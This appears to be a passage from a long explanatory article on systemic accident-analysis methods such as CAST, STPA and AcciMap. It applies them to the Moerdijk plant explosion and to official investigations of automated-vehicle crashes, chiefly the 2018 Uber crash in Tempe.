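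The context at one level often includes an unsafe action at the level above, so the analysis moves upwards. The operators did not know about the 30°C limit because the work instructions omitted it. Operators, perhaps not the same ones, had written those instructions from earlier ones. The instructions left out much of the information that Shell's own format required, which any competent review should have caught. Leveson therefore records an inadequate review as an unsafe action by the plant's safety managers, and asks whether anyone did a review at all.

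An analyst can trace the belief about ethylbenzene in the same way. Tests of a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000 concentrated on normal production and left out start-up conditions. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its production process, which left more hexavalent chromium in the catalyst. The product's safety sheet listed the new composition but did not point out the change, and the safety engineers missed it. In 2014 the plant screened the catalyst for risk without a laboratory test, assuming it had the same properties as the old one.

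A CAST analysis uses the same entries for software as for people. The process control system had mostly correct information but was set up for normal production, so it gave the operators almost no help with the start-up. It also did not intervene when temperature and pressure rose sharply. The context includes its designers' assumption that a runaway reaction would raise the pressure by only a few bar. When the controller is software, asking why an action seemed right soon leads to asking what the developers assumed.

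A process model is easier to analyse when it consists of a few variables that an engineer can read. Driving software that has learned from data may have no such variables. Researchers have developed CASCAD, a version of CAST for automated driving.

### Why it seemed right at the time

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once the outcome is known, that people could and should have foreseen it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists it among the common traps in explaining accidents. Phrases such as "should have" and "could have" are a sign of it. The official inquiry into the Clapham Junction collision, which Leveson quotes, concluded that hindsight can make almost any human action look flawed.

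CAST analysts try to counter the bias by asking why an action seemed right at the time, rather than who failed. Leveson takes this approach from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. Its premise is that, apart from a few sociopaths, nobody does something they expect to cause an accident. Saying that someone "failed" expresses disapproval without explaining anything, and it usually leads to a recommendation to retrain or replace them. If the analyst finds that a screen did not show the rate of heating, the company can change the screen.

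Shell's policy on unsafe conditions required operators to "Stabilize, Slowdown, and Stop" when the process went outside its limits, so on paper they had both the duty and the authority to prevent the explosion. But the policy allowed alarms to continue during a start-up as long as there was no danger, and the operators did not have the knowledge to judge the danger. Critical limits were missing from their instructions or were wrong. Leveson observes that many companies have such policies, which do little for safety and make it easy to blame operators afterwards. Drivers using partial automation get much the same kind of instruction when they are told to be ready to take over "with or without warning".

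The question doesn't remove hindsight altogether. An analyst decides which actions to call unsafe after learning the outcome, and if the unit had started normally, nobody would have listed the 50°C rate. Assuming good faith can also lead to conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Earlier that night, the device that closed the pipe to the flare had triggered, and someone had reopened the pipe by hand. When the device triggered again, nobody reopened the pipe, and the Dutch Safety Board's report did not explain why. Leveson rightly lists distraction and alarm design as things to check, but still concludes that the operators acted "appropriately or at least understandably". The evidence can't show that leaving the pipe closed was either appropriate or understandable.

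Some people knowingly cut corners. An analyst should still ask why, since a manager may have rewarded speed or the person may have done the same thing many times without harm. But the analyst should also be willing to write that somebody knew the risk and took it.

### Flaws in the structure as a whole

After examining each controller, the analyst looks for problems that involve several of them. Henderson's summary lists communication and coordination, the safety information system, the design of safety management, culture, change over time, economics and the system's environment. The safety information system is whatever an organisation uses to record hazards and incidents and get the records to the people who need them.

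Several of these apply at Moerdijk. Because of poor communication, the designers' limit on heating did not reach the unit's operators. The work instructions also left out the nitrogen flow the designers had calculated, 475 kilograms per hour, because engineers at the plant thought operators should be free to vary it.

A Shell plant of the same design at Nanhai, in China, had already had a runaway reaction, with temperatures hundreds of degrees above what the designers thought possible, but nobody at Shell revised the assumption. The most likely explanation is a failure of the safety information system. Leveson asks whether the information ever reached Moerdijk, whether staff there had it and did not look at it, or whether they looked and decided that it did not apply to them. Each answer would call for a different remedy.

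Over time, the catalyst's composition moved away from the one the company had tested, and staff changed procedures without the risk assessment that Shell's own rules required. Dutch regulators left companies to find their own shortcomings, partly because the regulators were short of money and staff. Their yearly inspections checked that the right procedures existed on paper, with a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

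There is less evidence about culture and economic pressure. Leveson asks whether the control system's designers put productivity ahead of safety, but she has no document showing whether they did, so she leaves the question open. This is better than finding something under every heading in a list of systemic factors, which an analyst will be tempted to do, much as an AcciMap analyst may feel obliged to fill the upper levels.

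This part comes closer than a basic AcciMap to describing drift, because it requires the analyst to ask what had changed. The control structure still shows the system at only one moment. For a thesis on a naval shipyard, included in MIT's list of STAMP research, the student added a separate simulation model to show how problems reinforced each other over time.

### Recommendations and how to check them

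The recommendations should strengthen the control structure against a whole class of accidents. An obvious recommendation after Moerdijk would be to add the 30°C limit to the work instructions. Leveson goes further and recommends that the control system help operators in every unusual phase of operation and that the company change how it produces work instructions. She leaves the physical repairs to a qualified chemical engineer.

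In Henderson's summary, each recommendation also needs someone responsible for it, a priority, a schedule, a budget and feedback on whether it worked. Recommendations are control actions too, and a company that issues them without checking the result may wrongly believe for years that it has solved the problem.

Suppose the analyst of the invented crash recommends a new, unmistakable sound when the automated steering switches off. The carmaker could test whether it works by measuring how many seconds drivers take to put their hands on the wheel after they brake. If the delay stays the same, the company can learn that the sound hasn't worked before anyone else crashes.

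Another kind of check monitors the assumptions behind a design. Leveson calls these checks assumption-based leading indicators because they can give warning before an accident. The Moerdijk design assumed that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, and a routine check for changes in the catalyst would have shown that this assumption needed retesting.

CAST tends to produce many recommendations. MIT's list includes a 2024 analysis of a hospital laboratory error that added dozens to the changes made after the first investigation. The first investigation may have missed a great deal, but the number alone doesn't show that the extra recommendations were good, and a hospital can't carry out dozens at once.

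### Reusing an STPA after an accident

STPA uses the same model as CAST before an accident happens, to look for all the scenarios that could occur rather than explain the one that did. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes it as a hazard analysis that covers unsafe interactions between components as well as component failures. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions that could lead to a hazard, and works out scenarios in which a controller might give them.

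A developer with an STPA on file therefore has a control structure, which can save the accident analyst much of the work in the second part. The analyst has to check it against how the organisation was really working on the day of the accident, and can then search the STPA's list of scenarios for the one that happened.

Suppose the carmaker in the invented crash had done an STPA. If it included the scenario in which the steering switches off while the driver believes it is on, the developers foresaw the accident and either did nothing about it or relied on a control that did not work, such as the chime. If the scenario is missing, the analysis may have been incomplete from the start, or the system may have changed since. For instance, the team may have done the STPA on the old car, in which braking left the steering on. A carmaker with an incomplete analysis should look for what else it missed,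 while one with an outdated analysis needs a rule about when to redo it.

Even a long hazard analysis may not include the accident scenario. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an expert team used HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from the intended operation. The team produced 436 actions before the plant opened, yet missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. STPA should do better on accidents involving software and people, but an analyst who treats any earlier model as complete will tend to force the accident into a scenario already listed.

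### What a CAST costs

The main drawback of CAST is the time it takes. An analyst has to make the same entries for every controller, from the software to the regulator, and answering one question tends to raise another. Hospitals typically spend 20 to 90 person-hours on a root cause analysis, and the staff who do it have little time for training and usually no background in engineering. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson co-supervised, found that shortages of time and knowledge limit the use of CAST in health care, but that staff could feasibly learn and apply it.

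CAST also requires expertise in both the method and the technology. Leveson invented the method but writes that she knows "very little about chemical engineering", and had to make up her own notation for the plant's diagram. Analysing an automated-vehicle crash could require people who understand machine learning, human attention, vehicle engineering and company management. Leveson also complains that published comparisons of STPA with older methods often use inexperienced STPA teams, who do it badly. She may be right, but a method that gives good results only when experts use it costs more to use, and its supporters can always blame a poor result on the team.

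Access to evidence is probably the hardest problem for outsiders. Much of the Moerdijk analysis consists of questions that nobody could answer once the investigation had closed, such as who decided to leave the start-up phase out of the control system, why the unit had no emergency stop button, and why people with no experience of this start-up were running it. A CAST team working during the investigation could have asked the people concerned, but a researcher working from a published report can only record the questions.

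Other methods have the same trouble. JRC (2018), a summary from the European Commission's research centre, covers teams that applied other methods, including AcciMap and STEP, to the same explosion. It warns that using STEP on a finished report can leave many questions about when things happened and what caused them. The problem is worse for CAST than for most methods because CAST depends on knowing what people believed, and accident reports often record only what they did. For a crash involving an automated vehicle, the developer may hold nearly all the relevant evidence, including the software's detection logs, the safety driver's training records and the managers' messages.

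Real systems may not fit the hierarchy either. Leveson says that control need not mean a chain of command, but the diagram still places each controller above what it controls. A carmaker may buy its driving software from a much larger company that it can hardly direct. In a partially automated car, the driver supervises the software, but the software also monitors the driver through a camera and sounds an alarm when the driver looks away, so each controls the other. At Moerdijk, the operator and the software sometimes took turns controlling the reactors' temperature, and Leveson asks whether anyone could always tell which was in charge. An analyst can draw arrows both ways, but which controller goes on top is then partly a matter of choice, and that choice can affect whose actions look like a failure of supervision.

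## What official investigations of automated-vehicle crashes conclude

Researchers who apply AcciMap or CAST to an automated-vehicle crash usually work from an official report, so what they can find depends on what the investigators collected and why. Several bodies may investigate the same crash, and they can reach different conclusions even when they agree on every fact, because each is answering a different question.

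### Who investigates, and why

Police investigate whether somebody committed an offence. They can get a warrant for a driver's blood or phone, and they give their findings to prosecutors, who decide what they could prove in court against a particular person or company. A company's shift planning matters to them only if it bears on a charge.

NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. NHTSA sets minimum standards for new cars and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A test vehicle with a safety driver fits this division badly, since it may not be obvious whether the person or the software is in control.

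The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates accidents in every form of transport. Congress requires it to determine their "probable causes" and recommend safety improvements. It can't fine a company or recall a car, and the recipients of its recommendations can decline them. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, states that NTSB investigations are not meant to determine liability, and federal law keeps the agency's reports out of civil suits for damages. Companies and agencies with relevant knowledge take part in investigations as "parties". In the Tempe investigation these were Volvo, Uber's self-driving unit and the Arizona Department of Transportation, all of which had something to lose from the result.

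The NTSB's reports have a fixed format. They begin with facts and analysis, followed by a numbered list of findings in no order of importance. The next part is the probable cause, a statement of a few sentences that gives one cause or a small group of causes and then the factors "contributing to" the crash. The reports end with recommendations to named organisations.

The inquiries often share evidence. In Tempe, police obtained records of what the safety driver's phone was streaming, and the NTSB used them. NTSB investigators also watched the police test how far away a driver could see a person at the crash site at night.

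### Britain's planned inspectors

Britain has had no specialist body to investigate road crashes. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for one, but only for crashes involving automated vehicles. The body's inspectors are to identify and reduce the risks of these vehicles without apportioning blame or liability.

The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, models its planned automated-vehicle inspectors on the existing branches that investigate air, sea and rail accidents. The inspectors will be civil servants who act independently of government, and they will publish reports and non-binding recommendations. They will be able to investigate near misses, and crashes in which nobody suspects that the automated vehicle was at fault. A separate regulator will enforce the rules and impose penalties. A "firewall" will prevent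 it from obtaining the inspectors' evidence, so that an engineer can tell an inspector about a mistake without helping the regulator build a case against the company.

The scheme covers an incident only if an authorised automated vehicle was on the road at the time. It therefore seems to exclude partially automated vehicles and prototypes that still need a safety driver. If so, the inspectors could not have investigated any of the crashes described below had they happened in Britain.

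In 2026 the scheme was still some way from taking effect. Almost all of the Act depends on further regulations, according to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*. The call for evidence closed only on 5 March, and the department had left many practical questions about the inspectors to a later consultation. On 17 June the minister Simon Lightwood, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), announced a consultation on a different part of the Act.

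### Tempe: the last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car, which had been driving itself for 19 minutes along a test route. The road was dry and lit, and there was no crosswalk where she was crossing. Researchers have since analysed the crash with AcciMap, CAST and several other methods, largely using the facts the NTSB established.

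The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path, and what the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
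| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the left lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, but partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software registered an emergency and held back the brakes |
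| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's steady walk across the road. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along the next lane. None of these predictions put her in front of the car until it was too late to steer around her.

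Even the right classification might not have been enough. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's movement if the classification held steady. Yet the company trained its safety drivers for mid-block crossings, using motorised dummies, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way.

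The NTSB gives slightly inconsistent explanations for why the software never recognised a pedestrian. In one place it blames the absence of a crosswalk, and in another the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second explanation fits the design better, because the crosswalk rule affected only the software's prediction of where a pedestrian would go.

### The delay before braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or deceleration that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the safety driver could take over. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system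 did not alert the safety driver when the second began.

If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

In Tempe the delay used up nearly all of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the speed at impact only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash Uber removed the delay and let braking force build up four times as fast. With both changes, the car would have hit Herzberg at a little over 20 mph. She would have been much more likely to survive at that speed, but avoiding the collision depended on what happened in the seconds before that.

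### The Volvo systems that Uber switched off

Volvo had equipped the car with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Both were automatically disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons. The two companies' radars worked on the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems.

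Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its own systems avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about the 43 mph upper limit of Volvo's pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with the same model at the same speed, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably. It seems likely that the standard car would have done much better than the experimental one.

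The technical conflict was also solvable. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

### One safety driver instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and was ready to take over, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet for the notes and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the work easier, but the safety driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody else was there to spot a hazard or object if the driver used a phone.

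Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. A cabin camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., shortly before the car reached a public road.

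She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed that she had not touched it. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said in court that she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The camera did not show the bottom of the console, so the NTSB's conclusion that she was watching her own phone is an inference from the direction of her gaze, the streaming records and footage of her putting a phone there before the trip. The inference is strong, but if she was reading a work message instead, Uber would have been part of the distraction.

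The NTSB also estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Such a driver might have missed her while the car was finishing a bend, but she would have been in plain view once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before the impact. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

### Uber's management and Arizona's rules

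Uber banned its safety drivers from using phones, could dismiss anyone caught doing so, and had cameras in the cars to check. Managers rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. They still identified 18 safety drivers who had used phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that drivers were using phones both before and after it removed the second person from the car. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez.

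Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience in safety management. Uber never tested Vasquez for drugs, even after Herzberg's death, although company policy required tests on hiring, at random and after crashes. The NTSB didn't think Vasquez was impaired, but it treated the missing tests as evidence that Uber did not apply its own rules.

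Arizona placed few requirements on companies testing automated vehicles. A 2015 executive order let them test without applying for permission. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside, so Uber, which used safety drivers, submitted nothing. California required a permit. NHTSA had published guidance and invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but it did not evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, although 62 developers held permits to test in California. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported 20 months later, any other developer could still test there as Uber had.

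### The probable cause of the Tempe crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three shortcomings to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did too little to oversee testing.

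This statement leaves out much of the report. Only two of the 19 findings are directly about what Vasquez did. Five are about the design of the car and its safety systems, but the statement does not mention the software's changing classifications, the delay before braking or the disabled Volvo systems, except to the extent that "risk assessment" covers them. It also omits NHTSA, although the NTSB addressed two of its six recommendations to that agency. Nor does it mention the city of Tempe, which had laid a decorative brick pattern on the median that looked like a footpath and led to the place where Herzberg crossed. The city replaced the pattern with rocks after the crash.

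### What happened in law

Tempe police said in 2018 that the crash was "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019). The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. She sent the case back and advised getting an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat, Vasquez, would or should have seen. The only remaining criminal question was whether Vasquez was liable.

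Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday, the prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, so that a crash was bound to happen eventually.

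Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. It closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and laid Vasquez off. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

### Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, drifted out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California. It entered the space between the highway and an exit ramp, sped up to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver.

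In its 2020 report, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, together with the driver's failure to respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash. The NTSB attributed the severity of the injuries to the metal cushion in front of the barrier, which had been crushed in an earlier crash and not repaired. The highway patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transportation department was slow to make such repairs. Unlike in the Tempe report, the statement of probable cause lists the automation first.

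### Two crashes with Ford's hands-free system

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways as long as they watch the road. A camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In 2024, two drivers using BlueCruise in Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars within eight days of each other. The NTSB published its final findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

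In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver said he had been glancing at the screen for directions to a charging station. In Philadelphia on 3 March, a Ford driver who had been drinking was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when she hit one of two stopped cars and pushed it into the other. The drivers of both stopped cars died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

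The NTSB found several weaknesses in how Ford had designed the system:

- The camera system warned drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds in a row, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count.
- It could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.
- Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignored vehicles that its sensors had never seen moving, and the owner's manual did not specifically say so.
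- Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise.
- The speed-limit feature was optional and let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, even in roadworks.

Ford's reason for ignoring stationary vehicles was much like Uber's reason for the delay. At long range the sensors could mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous on a highway. Both companies reduced false alarms by relying on a person to handle the rare real emergency, even though that person had little to do while the automation was driving.

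Both statements of probable cause begin with the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, the driver failed to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors were the inability of Ford's system to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the road, which may have been due to its driver's drunkenness. In Philadelphia, the driver failed to respond because of impairment and distraction, again with overreliance on the automation. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise.

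"Overreliance" is a claim about what the drivers believed, and there is little evidence for it. NTSB investigators did not interview the San Antonio driver and relied on what he had told the police and Ford. They couldn't establish how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with the car. Her behaviour is consistent with overreliance, but also with that of a drunk driver who would have looked at her phone in any car.

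KTVZ reported that a Ford spokesperson told CNN the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That may well be accurate, since the system worked as Ford had designed it. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

### How systemic the reports are

These reports cover much more than who broke the law, which is the question police investigate. The Tempe report covers software, staffing, management, state rules and federal policy, which is roughly the range of an AcciMap. It also explains several decisions, as a CAST analyst would want, including why Uber delayed braking, switched off Volvo's systems and removed the second person from the car.

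Official investigations explain less at the higher levels of the system, such as management and government. The NTSB traces Uber's shortcomings to its safety culture and largely stops there. It does not explain why a unit with 1,000 employees had nobody in charge of safety, what deadlines its managers faced, or why Arizona's government chose such light rules. A CAST analyst would treat "inadequate safety culture" as something to explain. The NTSB had no formal model to prompt those questions but, unlike later researchers, it had access to the people who could have answered them.

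The recommendations are more systemic than the statements of cause. The NTSB addressed the six after Tempe and the six new ones after the Ford crashes to regulators, Arizona, an association of state officials, Uber and Ford, and none to drivers. But it has to persuade the recipients to act. After a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. In its 2026 report, it found the same weakness in Ford's cars and asked NHTSA to make effective driver monitoring compulsory.

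### Should the human come first?

The order matters because people outside the NTSB read it as a ranking. Newsday reported that the board had found Vasquez's inattention to be the "main cause", which is a natural reading of the statement but not the NTSB's wording. The Arizona State Law Journal asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her situation. By the NTSB's estimate, she would not have needed to respond instantly, but she would have needed to keep watching the road for hours while the car drove itself. That is harder, and the NTSB itself concluded from research on automation that "humans are very poor at this task."

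Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added a statement calling the crash predictable. He criticised Vasquez for watching her phone and Herzberg for where she crossed. He also applied the phrase "automation complacency" to Uber's managers, who had stopped putting a second person in the car because everything was going so well. On that view, the managers and the safety driver made the same mistake, but the first sentence of the probable cause includes only the safety driver's.

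There is a reasonable case for putting Vasquez first in the NTSB's statement of cause. The evidence about her is the strongest in the report, since it comes from video, phone records and a calculation of stopping distances. She knew the rule, and she started the show before the software had driven on a public road that night, so her attention did not simply drift. The NTSB also has to state a cause, and a list of a dozen equal factors would give readers little idea of where to start.

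But the test that the NTSB applied to Vasquez, whether the crash would have happened if she had been attentive, does not single her out. Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the crash too, and so would software that kept track of where Herzberg had been. In Mountain View, as in Tempe, the automation failed and a distracted person did not correct it, yet the NTSB's Mountain View statement put the automation's failure first. The best explanation for the difference is probably that Uber's software was experimental. Everyone expected it to make mistakes, and Vasquez's job was to catch them. That makes her lapse more serious, but it counts at least as much against the people who decided to make one unsupervised person the last protection against software they expected to fail.

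## The 2018 Tempe crash examined by eight methods

Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash with eight different methods and recommended AcciMap before the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019. Their study appeared that year both as a guide for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, and as a paper by Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Maggie Stanton.

Stanton and colleagues compared the methods because the RAC Foundation needed one for analysing road crash data. In June 2018 the British government gave the foundation £480,000 to run a three-year trial of better crash investigation, and several English police forces were hiring staff to collect the data. Stanton and colleagues accepted that a national investigation body could not map every road death in Britain. It would concentrate on crashes that killed several people and on types of crash that kept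 happening. The method therefore had to be fairly quick, and analysts had to be able to combine its results across many crashes.

They chose the Tempe crash because the method would have to work for automated vehicles as well as ordinary ones. They also thought the crash closely resembled an ordinary collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, which is true of the impact but much less true of the months before it.

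The foundation's call for proposals had named four methods: AcciMap, CAST, fault tree analysis and HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme), which sorts failures into fixed categories. Stanton added two from recent research, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) and EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork). Crash analysts suggested the other two, Bow-Tie and STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting).

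### What the AcciMap and the CAST contained

The AcciMap began with an Actor Map of 19 actors, a few of which were objects such as the bicycle and the road signs. The AcciMap has 39 decisions, actions and events on eight levels, two more than the standard version, because the researchers put international influences and national committees above government. The CAST analysis is a single diagram of the control structure, with a flaw noted at each level.

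| Part of the system | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| International influences | No international standard for vehicle automation | The same; Volvo let Uber switch off its safety system |
| Government | The law allowed testing on public roads; Arizona's governor encouraged it | No regulations for testing; no risk assessment |
| Regulators and associations | No standard from SAE International; California revoked the registration of Uber's cars | No SAE standard for road testing; a brick path that looked like a crossing |
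| Company | Uber disputed the need for permits and moved its testing to Arizona | Training and procedures did not guard against phone use; Uber missed the hazard in switching off Volvo's system |
| Local or operational management | Engineers switched off Volvo's system; one person worked each eight-hour shift | Police did not arrest a "cyclist" who was under the influence of drugs |
| Driving | The safety driver watched a show; Herzberg crossed away from the crossing; the software classified her at the third attempt | No warning to the safety driver and no braking; the software misclassified Herzberg |
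| Equipment and surroundings | Brick path; small, unlit signs; phone | Herzberg did not obey the sign |

The AcciMap best explains how Uber came to test in Arizona. California's regulators asked Uber to get permits, and Uber replied that it didn't need them because a person was in the driver's seat. The regulators revoked its vehicle registrations, and the governor of Arizona encouraged the company to test there. The NTSB's official report later described California's permit system but left out Uber's dispute with the regulators, which the AcciMap includes.

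The same part of the AcciMap also shows a guess as if it were a finding. Stanton and colleagues write that the governor's decision "may have been" (in the guide) or "was likely" (in the paper) based on expected economic growth. The AcciMap has a box for perceived economic growth, with no sign of that uncertainty.

The CAST diagram puts the police and Uber's supervisors at the level of local supervision. Its oddest entry is that the police failed to arrest Herzberg, who was on foot, pushing a bicycle. The diagram does not include what the supervisors did, although their job was to supervise the safety driver. From this diagram, Stanton and colleagues concluded that there were failures at all levels, "to do mainly with control rather than feedback".

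### What the other six methods added

| Method | How it represents the crash | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Three conditions that all had to hold: Herzberg crossed there, automatic braking did not act, and the safety driver reacted too late | Everything above the engineers' decisions and the design of the shifts |
| HFACS | Failures in four categories, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences | Government and regulators |
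| FRAM | 13 functions, such as "detect obstacles" and "warn driver", of which 7 did not work as expected | Uber's management, regulators and government |
| EAST | Networks of tasks, information, and people and equipment, with 22 of 61 points broken | Every organisation, since the networks cover only the scene |
| Bow-Tie | Six threats, the defences that should have stopped them, and the consequences | Regulation and policy |
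| STEP | A timeline for each person and object, from the garage to the emergency call | Workplace, management and government |

These diagrams mostly repeat the facts at the bottom of the AcciMap, and four of them hardly mention the company. The fault tree, the oldest of the eight methods, lists three reasons why the safety driver was watching her phone: long, repetitive shifts, working alone, and "complacency" about the reliability of the automation. None of the other seven analyses, including AcciMap and CAST, mentions complacency, which the NTSB later included in its probable cause.

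We can conclude little from this about fault trees in general. The method doesn't prompt an analyst to consider complacency, and an AcciMap could have included it too. The same people drew all eight diagrams from the same facts, and they happened to think of complacency while drawing the fault tree.

### The ratings

Stanton and colleagues judged the methods on four sets of criteria. Two, drawn from Rasmussen, were whether a method covers all six levels of his system and how many of the seven principles of accident causation it can represent. The third was methodological, such as reliability and complexity, and the fourth practical, such as the training needed. The raters were Stanton, Salmon and Walker, who had 32, 17 and 19 years of experience in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and organisations.

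| Criterion | AcciMap | CAST | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels covered, out of 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Principles covered, out of 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | No rating | High |
| Evidence of validity | Medium | No rating | High |
| Complexity | Low | High | Medium |
| Need for subject experts | Medium | High | High |
| Ease of tracing influences | High | Medium | Medium |
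| Suitability for road crashes | High | High | Medium |
| Built-in classification of factors | No | Yes | No |
| Ease of use | High | Low | Medium |
| Time to apply | Low | High | Medium |
| Training needed | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of interpretation | High | Medium | High |
| Evidence of practical impact | Medium | Medium | High |

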